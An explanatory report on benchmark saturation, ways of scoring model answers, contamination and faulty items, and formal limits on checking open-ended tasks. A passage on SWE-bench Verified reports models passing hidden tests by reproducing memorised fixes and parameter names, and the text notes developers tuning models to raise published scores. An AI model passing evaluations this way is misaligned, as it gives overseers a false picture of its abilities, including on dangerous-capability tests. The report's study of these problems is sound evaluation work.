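# Benchmark saturation and the evaluation of language models on tasks without a single checkable answer

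## Benchmarks, ceilings and ways of scoring an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores also inform regulation and decisions about where to use models (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*). Benchmarking has become harder for two reasons. Many benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within a few years of release, and people now use models for work that has no answer key, such as giving medical advice, drafting a contract or judging whether an argument holds up.

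### A score and its margin of error

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items a model gets right. HLE-Diamond, for example, is a set of 1,000 hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI refined from an older test, Humanity's Last Exam. In October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 answered 68% of them correctly.

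Those 1,000 questions are a sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. This variation is called sampling error, and it is usually measured by the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n items. For a score of 68% on 1,000 questions, that is √(0.68 × 0.32/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, which here is 68% give or take 2.9 points. If someone drew many such tests and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the model's true rate.

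OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 64% on the same questions, 4 points below Opus 5.5. Both scores carry error, so the margin on the difference is wider than the margin on either score. It is about 4.1 points, which makes the gap just too small to conclude that Astra is worse. Because the questions were the same, an analyst with the item-by-item results could run a paired comparison, which usually narrows the margin. Claude Fable 5.1, at 60%, is clearly behind Opus 5.5.

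Half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning and half tests knowledge. The two leading models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 78% on reasoning, but on knowledge Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 50%. That 8-point gap is larger than the margin of error for 500 questions, which is about 6 points. A single accuracy figure hides the fact that the models differ only on knowledge.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. This is a problem for tests of long, realistic work, which tend to have few tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on technical jobs at a computer's command line, has 66. For the top score of 67%, the same formula gives a margin of about 11 points. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the error from chance variation between runs but not the error from the choice of tasks.

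A model's score also depends on its settings. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 on its composite index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task.

### When the best models bunch together

Every benchmark has a ceiling, the highest score a model can get in practice, and it is often below 100%. In 2026 Artificial Analysis revised AA-LCR, its set of 100 questions about long documents, and corrected 16 of the answer keys. Before the correction, a model that answered every question correctly could have lost up to 16 points because of mistakes in the keys. Disagreement among graders lowers the ceiling in much the same way.

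Akhtar and colleagues use the ceiling to distinguish saturation from stagnation, which people often confuse. In both cases, the differences between the best models' scores are no longer statistically significant. Those scores are near the ceiling when a benchmark has saturated and well below it when it has stagnated. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index in September for that reason, while calling it an exceptional test.

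FrontierCode 2.0, in which models make changes to real software projects, is an example of stagnation. When the software company Cognition released it in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led at 46%, with three other models tied at 42%. The test has 132 tasks, with three attempts at each. The margin of error on the difference between two models is roughly 12 points if the repeat attempts add no information, and 7 if each counts as a fresh task, so a 4-point gap means little. A top score of 46% still leaves plenty of room for improvement, unless more than half the tasks are broken. By the definition above, the benchmark was therefore already stagnant at the top when it was released, although it still separates the leaders from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 28%.

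The two conditions are hard to tell apart in practice because nobody knows exactly where a ceiling lies. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in, and admit that reliable estimates of ceilings and of noise are rare. By that measure, the top model is always at the "ceiling", even if its score is low. If scores cluster tightly at 40%, someone has to look at the items to decide what the cluster means.

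Reaching human level on a benchmark is different from saturation or stagnation. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue of tests, gives the human results on GPQA as 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts with access to the web. If one model scored 70% and another 85%, both would beat the experts, but 198 questions would still be enough to tell the two models apart. Models can also score too close together to distinguish while remaining far below the experts. The human level itself depends on which people are tested, and on GPQA the two groups differ by 31 points. Many benchmarks have no good human measurement at all.

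### Five ways to score an answer

The most mechanical method is to match the answer with a key. Artificial Analysis' account of its methods, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, describes a script for multiple-choice tests that looks for a closing line such as "Answer: C", tries a series of looser patterns if it finds none, and takes the last match in case the model corrected itself. Scoring requires no judgement once someone has written the key, but a model can still get answers right by guessing. Random guessing scores 25% on average with four options and 10% with ten, as in the graduate-level test MMLU-Pro.

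For programming and other computer work, evaluators run software tests on the model's output. A model passes a Terminal-Bench task only if its work passes every test, and the tests run in a container isolated from the model's workspace. Software tests can also give wrong results. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis stopped programs in SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, after 60 seconds, so some correct but slow code failed. The firm then raised the limit to 300 seconds.

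A correct answer may be written differently from the reference answer, as when a model writes 3/2 and the key has 1.5. Evaluators often handle such cases with a model judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade the output of other models, which checks whether the two answers are equivalent. For HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis gives the judge the question, the response and the reference answer, and instructs it to decide only whether the answers match, without attempting the problem itself. The choice of judge can still affect scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly and rankings were largely unchanged when it upgraded its judges in August 2026.

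A rubric replaces the reference answer with a list of criteria, often with points attached, and the grader decides whether the answer meets each one. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from Surge AI, pairs 100 tasks on long professional documents with 1,275 expert-written criteria, about 13 per task. It uses all-pass scoring, so an answer earns credit only if it meets every criterion. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, the model judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the source document, so it can catch only the errors that the experts wrote a criterion for.

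Pairwise comparison doesn't require anyone to define a good answer in advance. The grader receives two answers to the same task, with the models' names removed, and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis uses this method in GDPval-AA, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, with models as the graders. It converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system used in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. These ratings don't show whether either answer was good enough to use, and they are subject to sampling error. In late November 2026, three models were effectively tied on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, with ratings of 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856 and margins of error of 25 to 27 points.

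### Free-form is not the same as open-ended

Whether a test uses multiple choice or written answers is a poor guide to whether its task is checkable, meaning that a fixed procedure can sort the answers into right and wrong. On HLE-Diamond, the model writes its own answer, and Artificial Analysis files the test under "Open Answer". The task is still checkable, because the judge only compares the response with a correct answer, described in its prompt as "precise and unambiguous". CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, is also checkable. A model may work through pages of derivation, but it submits a number, a formula or a short program, and a server grades it.

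An open-ended task has no answer or set of answers that a fixed procedure can recognise as correct. Writing a memo that advises a board on whether to enter a new market is one example. Two good memos might recommend opposite things, and a third might make the same recommendation as one of them for bad reasons.

Research papers do not always label benchmarks by this distinction. Akhtar and colleagues, for example, class 31 of their 60 benchmarks as open-ended based on the form of the response, so this group can include tests with answer keys.

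### What one current suite measures

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks into a single figure, and the firm draws on all of these scoring methods to produce it. Version 5.0 came out on 27 October 2026 with these weights:

| Benchmark | What the model does | How the answer is scored | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 scientific research tasks on a command line | Software tests | 15% |
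| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 technical jobs on a command line | Software tests | 10% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics problems | Grading server for numbers, formulas and code | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 office workflows in simulated business apps | Automatic checks on the final state of the apps | 5% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 factual questions, with a penalty for wrong guesses | Model judge with a reference answer | 15% |
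| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 academic questions | Model judge with a reference answer | 10% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to real software projects | Software tests plus a rubric with a model judge | 15% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 business tasks that end in files such as memos and spreadsheets | Rubric plus pairwise comparison | 15% |
| GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | Rubric, all-pass | 5% |

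Automatic checks account for 40% of the weight, and judges with a reference answer account for another 25%. The remaining 35% goes to FrontierCode, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, where rubrics or comparisons determine at least part of the score. Such different scores are awkward to average. An Elo rating, for example, has no natural maximum, so the firm subtracts 500 from the AA-Briefcase rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. The best rating at launch, 1,812, therefore counts as about 66 out of 100.

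The suite was quite different a year earlier. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, left the index in August 2025. In January 2026 the firm dropped MMLU-Pro, the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and the programming test LiveCodeBench. VentureBeat reported that AI companies had long cited all three in their marketing. GPQA Diamond followed in September. All five are now on the firm's list of legacy evaluations, and all could be graded by a script or a set of software tests. GDPval-AA, which is scored through judged comparisons, joined the index in January, and by September tests with rubrics or comparisons made up 35% of the weight. Version 5.0 then removed GDPval-AA, halved the weight of GDP.pdf and added FrontierCode, which left that share at 35%.

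These changes to the index make its headline scores hard to compare over time. Claude Opus 5 led the index in August 2026 with a score of 63. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5.0 in October with 58, although it rates 136 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval-AA. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, and he stores the two sets separately.

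The firm has continued to make small revisions. In version 5.0.1, in November, it regraded every model on CritPt after the benchmark's creators improved the grading. By the end of that month the index was at version 5.0.2, still with nine benchmarks, and the firm had added Terminal-Bench 4.1 to its catalogue, which has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated test scripts.

Evaluators hold four main views on where testing should go from here. Some want harder questions that a fixed procedure can still grade. Others want answers graded against a rubric in which experts spell out what a good answer must contain. A third group thinks quality belongs to the answer as a whole, so they prefer to compare two complete answers and choose the better one. A fourth group wants to assess more than the finished answer, including whether the argument behind it holds, whether the model stays consistent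 across related questions, and how its advice or predictions turn out.

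## Why benchmarks reach their ceilings quickly

The table covers four benchmarks from their release to late 2026. MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) are sets of academic questions. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 reported problems in open-source software.

| Benchmark | Release | Earlier best score | Later best score | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | March 2021 | 6.9% (GPT-2) | 99.2% (o3, 2025) | Left the Intelligence Index in August 2025 |
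| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4) | 94.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) | Left the index in September 2026 as saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 74.9% (August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) | Its creator stopped reporting scores in February 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | About 38% | 64.7% (Claude Opus 5 with tools, August 2026) | A refined 1,000-question version replaced it in the index in October 2026 |

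The scores for GPT-2, GPT-4 and o3 come from Akhtar and colleagues. The release date and first score they give for MATH-500 are those of MATH, the larger collection that the 500 problems come from. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, compiled the August 2026 scores from developers' own reports. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives both figures for SWE-bench Verified. The 38% for HLE is an estimate calculated from the spread and standard error that Akhtar and colleagues report for its top five models.

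GPQA Diamond lasted 34 months, and SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 before OpenAI abandoned it. Agarwal and Jain found no score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, for any of the four leading models they surveyed. The highest MMLU score they list is 90.6%, from the Indian model Sarvam-105B. On HLE with tools, Sarvam-105B scores 11.2%, while Claude Opus 5 scores 64.7%.

### An index of saturation

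Four famous benchmarks are a poor sample, so Akhtar and colleagues measured how widespread saturation is in a larger set. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards, then added some that were widely cited or filled gaps, such as multilingual tests. The final set had 60 benchmarks, all text-only. For each one, they recorded the top five scores and its age, size, format and other features.

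Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in that gap. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores, as fractions, and n for the number of items. The calculation has four steps:

1. Shrink the sample to an effective size: n_eff = √n.
2. Find the standard error of the gap: SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff).
3. Express the gap in standard errors: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
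4. Convert the result to a number between 0 and 1: S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the two models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" at 0.9 or more, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7 and "low" from 0.01 to 0.3.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and the top and fifth models score 92% and 90%. The effective sample size is √1,000, or about 32, so the standard error of the gap is about 7.2 points. The 2-point gap is then 0.28 standard errors, which gives an index of about 0.93, or "very high" saturation. If step 2 uses all 1,000 items instead, the standard error drops to 1.3 points and the same gap becomes 1.56 standard errors, which gives an index of about 0.09, or "low" saturation.

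With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. MATH-500 had an index of 0.92, with its top five models scoring between 98.2% and 99.2%. HLE had an index of 0.22, with its top five models spread over 11.4 points.

### How far to trust the count

The worked example shows how much depends on the square root in step 1, which treats 1,000 questions as if there were only 32. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the raw counts the largest ones would have had tiny standard errors and very low index values. Some shrinkage is reasonable because leaderboards contain noise that the ordinary formula ignores, such as differences in prompts and test set-ups. But the square root is a compromise that nobody derived from a measurement of that noise.

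As a result, a benchmark can count as highly saturated while an ordinary significance test still separates its leaders. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, has a saturation index of 0.77. Akhtar and colleagues list it with 1,000 items and a gap of 3.9 points between the first and fifth models. With the full sample, that gap is about 2.9 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. HLE, by contrast, has a "low" index, but its gap is only 1.23 of the enlarged standard errors, so under the paper's own 95% rule, the first and fifth models would be indistinguishable.

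Akhtar and colleagues also tested other settings. The ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, but many benchmarks changed category. Only 48% stayed in the same category when the index used the top three models instead of the top five, 23% when it ignored test size, and 18% (11 of 60) when it used the full sample size. They say most of the moves were to a neighbouring category. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but the "29 of 60" figure counts benchmarks by category. Using the full sample size could only have lowered that count, because a larger effective sample always lowers the index unless the models tie.

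The index also doesn't account for how close scores are to the maximum. LiveBench, which its creators update regularly to limit contamination, had an index value of 0.99, among the highest in the study, although the leading models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to stagnation. The leading models therefore have similar scores on the 29 benchmarks, but an unknown number of those benchmarks still have room for higher scores.

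The underlying data also contains mistakes. A sample of the team's records lists 564 items for GPQA Diamond, which has 198. Correcting this moves the index from about 0.80 to 0.88, but the rating is "high" either way.

### Which benchmarks last longer

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with an index of at least 0.7 was 43% among those released in the past two years and 55% among those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless describe age as a strong predictor, because it had one of the two most consistent effects in a regression that included all the features. The regression explained 88% of the variation in the index, but a close fit is easy to get with 60 benchmarks and nine kinds of predictor. Age probably matters, but this study is weak evidence of how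 much.

Test size was the other consistent predictor, partly because of how the index is calculated. The number of items enters the index at step 1, so a bigger test gets a lower value even if the models are the same. With scores of 92% and 90%, the index is 0.98 for 100 items and 0.78 for 10,000. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but that follows from the formula for the standard error and would hold for any set of benchmarks.

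The most noticed finding by Akhtar and colleagues is that hiding test data "shows no protective effect", as they put it in their conference abstract. They compared 56 public benchmarks with four private ones. If secrecy had no effect, about two of the four should be saturated, and if it halved the rate, about one should be. Four cases are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, so the question is open. Artificial Analysis has acted on the assumption that secrecy helps. It doubled the weight of private material in its index to 40% in September 2026, to make the tests harder to game, and raised it to 60% in October.

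Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. This result is more believable, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the authors warn that age may still distort the comparison. They cite ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, as one example of a durable expert-made test. That example dated quickly, since GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 by August 2026, according to Agarwal and Jain. The best score on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, was 30.2%.

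Several other features made no clear difference. Multilingual benchmarks, which were 16 months younger on average than English-only ones, looked more durable only before the authors adjusted for age. Citation counts had no significant link with saturation after a similar adjustment, and multiple-choice tests were no less durable than those with written answers.

### Real gains in ability

The simplest explanation for rising scores is that models got better at the work. When a test's questions are all about equally hard, a fairly small improvement will take models from getting most of them wrong to getting most of them right, even without cheating or error.

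Results on new, private questions are the best evidence that benchmarks reach their ceilings quickly, since a model cannot have memorised answers that were never published. CritPt v2, the revised set of research-level physics problems, has 70 questions. Artificial Analysis reports that seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts at launch, so the firm dropped those and scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% on those 40. If it also solves the 30 dropped questions, its score on the full set would be about 84%, which is close to the ceiling for a newly released test.

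A revision of AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge, also suggests that models did not owe much of their performance to having seen public questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions it had made public and those that had become too easy, and repaired faulty ones. Scores on the test's combined index fell by an average of 2 points and a median of 0.6. If having seen the public questions had helped models much, removing them should have lowered scores more. However, Artificial Analysis made all three changes at once, so the drop does not isolate the effect of exposure.

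Scores on separately written tests also tend to agree. On GPQA Diamond, the figures that Agarwal and Jain collected run from 78.7% for Sarvam-105B through 87.2% for Inkling, a mid-sized model, to 94.1% for the leader. The same three tiers rank in the same order on HLE, at 11.2%, 46.0% and 64.7%. Some inflation is likely because developers reported these scores and both tests are public, but leaked answers alone probably would not produce the same order on both.

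### Contamination and repeated optimisation

Contamination, the presence of test items or close variants in a model's training data, is easy to demonstrate, but its effect on scores is hard to measure. Akhtar and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Balloccu and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. Also in 2024, Deng and colleagues removed parts of test questions and found that GPT-4 and Claude could fill in the gaps accurately enough to suggest that the questions were in their training data.

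OpenAI ran a more thorough check on SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the tests and the correct fix, and had 15 turns to get three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) to reveal details of the task. Another model judged how much task-specific information each reply contained, and a separate one checked that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. Staff then reviewed the worst cases by hand. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a correction to a rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers.

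Memory also helped models pass. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had probably been introduced around version 4.1 of the software, and added it. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers had judged almost impossible. If all of those successes came from memory, they would account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen over the preceding six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

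That estimate covers only the nearly impossible tasks. Memory may also have helped models solve ordinary tasks, and OpenAI gives no figure for the total effect. The company ran the same check on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it now recommends. It found rarer and milder contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

Scores can also rise gradually without any leak. Developers try different training data, prompts and settings, and keep whatever raises the numbers they publish. After a few years of this, models may be well adapted to a particular style of question. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that making scores go up is expensive but has "a much clearer playbook" than creating meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. Akhtar and colleagues favour repeated optimisation as the explanation for older tests being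 more saturated. Their data fit that explanation, but the age trend behind it was not statistically significant, and they acknowledge that the study can't identify the cause.

### Faulty items

Wrong answers in a benchmark's key matter little while models are weak, but they can account for a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong and a model scores 40%, they account for at most a twelfth of its errors. If the model scores 90%, they could account for half.

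SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case, partly because engineers had already checked its problems by hand. Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from problems that developers had reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the old code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. Some of those tests were unfair, so for the 2024 version OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three people checking each one independently, and kept 500.

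In its 2026 audit, OpenAI went back to 138 of the 500, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded one particular way of writing the solution. One task about a tool for drawing software diagrams failed any answer that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description.
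- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description never requested. The original change behind one mathematics task had fixed three separate problems. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the ceiling would be about 84%, 3 points above the best score at the time. After the audit, a leaderboard stuck at 81% looks much more like saturation than stagnation with a fifth of the work still to do. A model that scores well above 84% is presumably passing some tests from memory or by lucky guesses about what they require.

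The 84% is approximate. A fair attempt might pass a few of the faulty tests by chance, which would raise the ceiling, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't re-examine may contain more faults. Because the audit started from failures, it was also poorly suited to finding lenient tests, which inflate scores by letting bad code through. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, and runs 484 of the tasks.

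Faults like these are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions and contamination, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. The affected benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also 21 months older on average. More people have looked for mistakes in old, popular tests, so the correlation doesn't show that the faults caused the saturation.

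### Training on whatever can be checked

Jason Wei's explanation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from how developers train models. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but a few seconds to check. People can often make checking even easier by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics problem or tests for a program.

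This matters because of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The method needs a score for each attempt, and an automatic checker can supply millions of them. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five helpful properties:

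- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the checker at once.
- The verdict closely tracks real quality.
- Solutions can be ranked from better to worse, as well as sorted into right and wrong.

Wei argues that most popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four features, and even a pass-or-fail test can provide the fifth if its results are averaged over many items. The features that make a benchmark easy to score therefore also make it easy to train models on similar tasks. A developer who wants a better score on a programming benchmark can generate thousands of other programming tasks with tests attached, even without access to the benchmark itself. Training on these tasks may also make the model better at programming. On this account, saturation and real progress in checkable domains have the same cause.

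The mechanism is convincing, but the track record Wei cites for it is weaker evidence than it looks. He points out that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them so far, but he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare against, and the history can't show whether such tests would have lasted longer. The law is also worded in a way that makes it hard to disprove, since anyone can say that an unsolved task was not solvable or that it will be solved later.

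Checkability is also only part of the explanation. Every question on HLE-Diamond has a reference answer, yet the two leading models do far better on its reasoning half than on its knowledge half. Practice with a checker can improve how a model works through problems, but it is a poor way to teach the model an obscure fact it has never seen.

These explanations apply at different stages of a benchmark's use. Only real gains, helped by training on checkable tasks, could plausibly explain a rise as large as GPQA Diamond's, from 38.8% to 94.1%. Memorised items and faulty tests matter most near the end, when a few points decide which model leads. On SWE-bench Verified, each was large enough to obscure the score differences people were still using to compare models.

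### What a saturated test can still show

A benchmark saturates for the best models first and may still separate weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sarvam-105B are 15 points apart on GPQA Diamond, which is more than four standard errors even with only 198 questions. The test is still useful to developers of small or cheap models, and to anyone checking that a new version hasn't lost an old skill. If the questions are sound and the models haven't seen them, scores near the ceiling are also good news, because they mean that several models can do what the test measures.

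Saturation is a harder problem for tests of dangerous abilities, because these tests are mainly used to rule those abilities out. A low score on a fair test, after a serious attempt to get the model's best performance, is evidence that the model lacks the ability. Once scores approach the ceiling, the test can no longer provide that evidence.

SWE-bench Verified was partly a test of this kind. OpenAI created it under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking dangerous capabilities. OpenAI explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that the ability to complete software engineering tasks without supervision was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. Failing most of the tasks was some evidence that a model was below that level, but a score of 80.9% provides no such evidence. The contamination and the faulty tests also make that score an unreliable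 measure of the model's capability.

In slides for their conference talk, Akhtar and colleagues call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems "the worst case", because it creates false confidence that a question about a model's abilities has been settled. They think fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation are especially vulnerable, since governments often can't update the lists as fast as the tests become outdated.

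## What makes a task lack a single checkable answer

Wei's argument covers tasks that a machine can check. A task can fall outside that group for at least five reasons, and more information would remove only some of them.

A task can have many acceptable answers and still be checkable. Some Sudoku puzzles have several valid solutions, so in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) checked models' solutions against the puzzle's rules. Hundreds of slogans might suit a bakery, too many to list in an answer key, and there is no comparable rule for checking them. Knowing more about the bakery wouldn't provide one.

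Summaries pose a different problem because their quality comes in degrees. A reader may find one summary clearer than another without being able to say at what point a summary becomes correct. More careful measurement would make the ranking more reliable, but someone would still have to choose a pass mark.

Other prompts leave out a fact that would settle the answer. If a database records both when customers joined and when they last bought something, a request to sort them "by date" has two reasonable readings. A doctor may hesitate between three diagnoses until a blood test rules out two. Multiple-choice options can also supply the missing context. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) removed the options from GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and judged that only 126 were specific enough without them and had a single answer.

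A forecast of next year's inflation has one right answer, but nobody can grade it until next year. Other answers are impractical to establish, as when a company would have to run two strategies side by side for five years to learn which was better. More information would settle either question, but it may come too late to help anyone choose a model.

Experts can also agree on every fact and still disagree about an answer because their standards differ. One lawyer may want a contract clause that covers every contingency, while another wants a short one that the other side will sign. An evaluator can make the answer easier to check by specifying whose standard applies, but no further fact about the deal will settle which standard to choose.

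Many real tasks combine these problems. A good treatment plan may depend on a missing test result and on how much risk is worth taking, so the test result would settle only part of the question.

Requests with several valid answers are common in everyday use. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 37,426 prompts that people had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to sort them. GPT-4o classed 26,070 as open to several valid answers and 8,817 as having only one. These counts depend on GPT-4o's judgement and cover only English prompts of up to 200 characters, which leaves out most requests with a document or code attached.

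### A ceiling from information theory

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a formal way to separate the uncertainty that more context could remove from the uncertainty that it could not. The account uses these quantities:

- X is the input, such as a prompt.
- Y is the target output, the reference answer that the model should produce. It is a random variable, because one prompt can have several possible targets.
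- C is the latent context, meaning everything that bears on Y but is missing from X.
- H(Y), the entropy of Y, measures how uncertain the target is before anyone sees the prompt. For n equally likely outputs, it is log₂ n bits.
- I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the amount by which the prompt reduces that uncertainty. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known.

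Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling as R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about the output that the input resolves.

Suppose a test has two equally common prompts, one asking for a bakery slogan and the other for a gym slogan. Each prompt has four equally likely reference slogans, so there are eight in all and H(Y) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Knowing the prompt narrows the eight slogans to four, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. The prompt therefore resolves 1 of the 3 bits, and R* is 1/3.

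The remaining gap, 1 − R*, is the sum of two parts, δr and δu. The resolvable gap, δr, comes from context that someone could supply, and the subjective gap, δu, comes from context that has no fixed value. They are defined as δr = I(Cr;Y|X)/H(Y) and δu = I(Cu;Y|X,Cr)/H(Y), where Cr and Cu are the resolvable and unresolvable parts of C. Suppose two of each business's slogans are playful and two are serious, and the owner firmly prefers one tone. Asking the owner would cut four options to two, which removes 1 bit, so δr is 1/3. If the choice between the last two depends only on the reader's taste, δu is also 1/3. Asking the owner raises the ceiling to 2/3, and no further question can raise it higher.

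The proof rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A model works only from X, so its output cannot carry more information about Y than X does, however large the model is. The two gaps give Majumdar three classes of task:

| Class | Gaps | Majumdar's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | δr = 0, δu = 0 | Arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
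| Ideally verifiable | δr > 0, δu = 0 | Factual questions, code with an ambiguous specification, medical diagnosis |
| Unverifiable | δu > 0 | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

Missing context fits the middle class well, and differing standards fit the last. Forecasts are harder to place because they have a definite answer, but nobody can add next year's inflation figure to a prompt today. Tasks whose answers vary in quality have no obvious place in the table, because Y is a target to reproduce and doesn't rank answers from better to worse.

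### Which answers count as the same

If the bakery's owner would be happy with any of the four slogans, a model that always writes one of them does the job every time, yet R* is still 1/3. Merging the acceptable slogans for each business leaves only two outcomes, "suits the bakery" and "suits the gym". H(Y) then falls to 1 bit, the prompt resolves all of it, and R* rises to 1, although only the decision about which answers are equivalent has changed.

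Majumdar makes this allowance for code. Two programs with different variable names count as the same if they pass the same tests, and R* is then 1 for a fully specified program. For longer outputs, Majumdar gives a limit that includes a tolerance:

1 − F ≥ [H(Y) − log₂(2N)]/B − R*

F is the probability that the output is close enough to the reference. N is the largest number of reference answers that a single output can be close enough to, and B is the maximum number of bits the output can hold. With eight slogans, B is 3. If only an exact match counts, N is 1 and the right-hand side is (3 − 1)/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so at least a third of attempts must fail. The true minimum is three-quarters, since the model can only guess which of four slogans the key contains. If any of a business's four slogans will do, N is 4 and the right-hand side falls to −1/3, which doesn't require any attempts to fail.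 A low R* therefore doesn't prevent success when the tolerance is wide enough.

Majumdar also argues that no fixed checker can be perfectly accurate when δu is above zero, because different people accept different outputs, and adds that a checker can handle many acceptable outputs. Majumdar is right to distinguish disagreement about what is acceptable from having many acceptable outputs, but δu doesn't capture this distinction unless someone has already merged the equivalent answers. If a copywriter writes one of two slogans depending on her mood, and every reader accepts both, δu is positive even though a checker that accepts both is never wrong.

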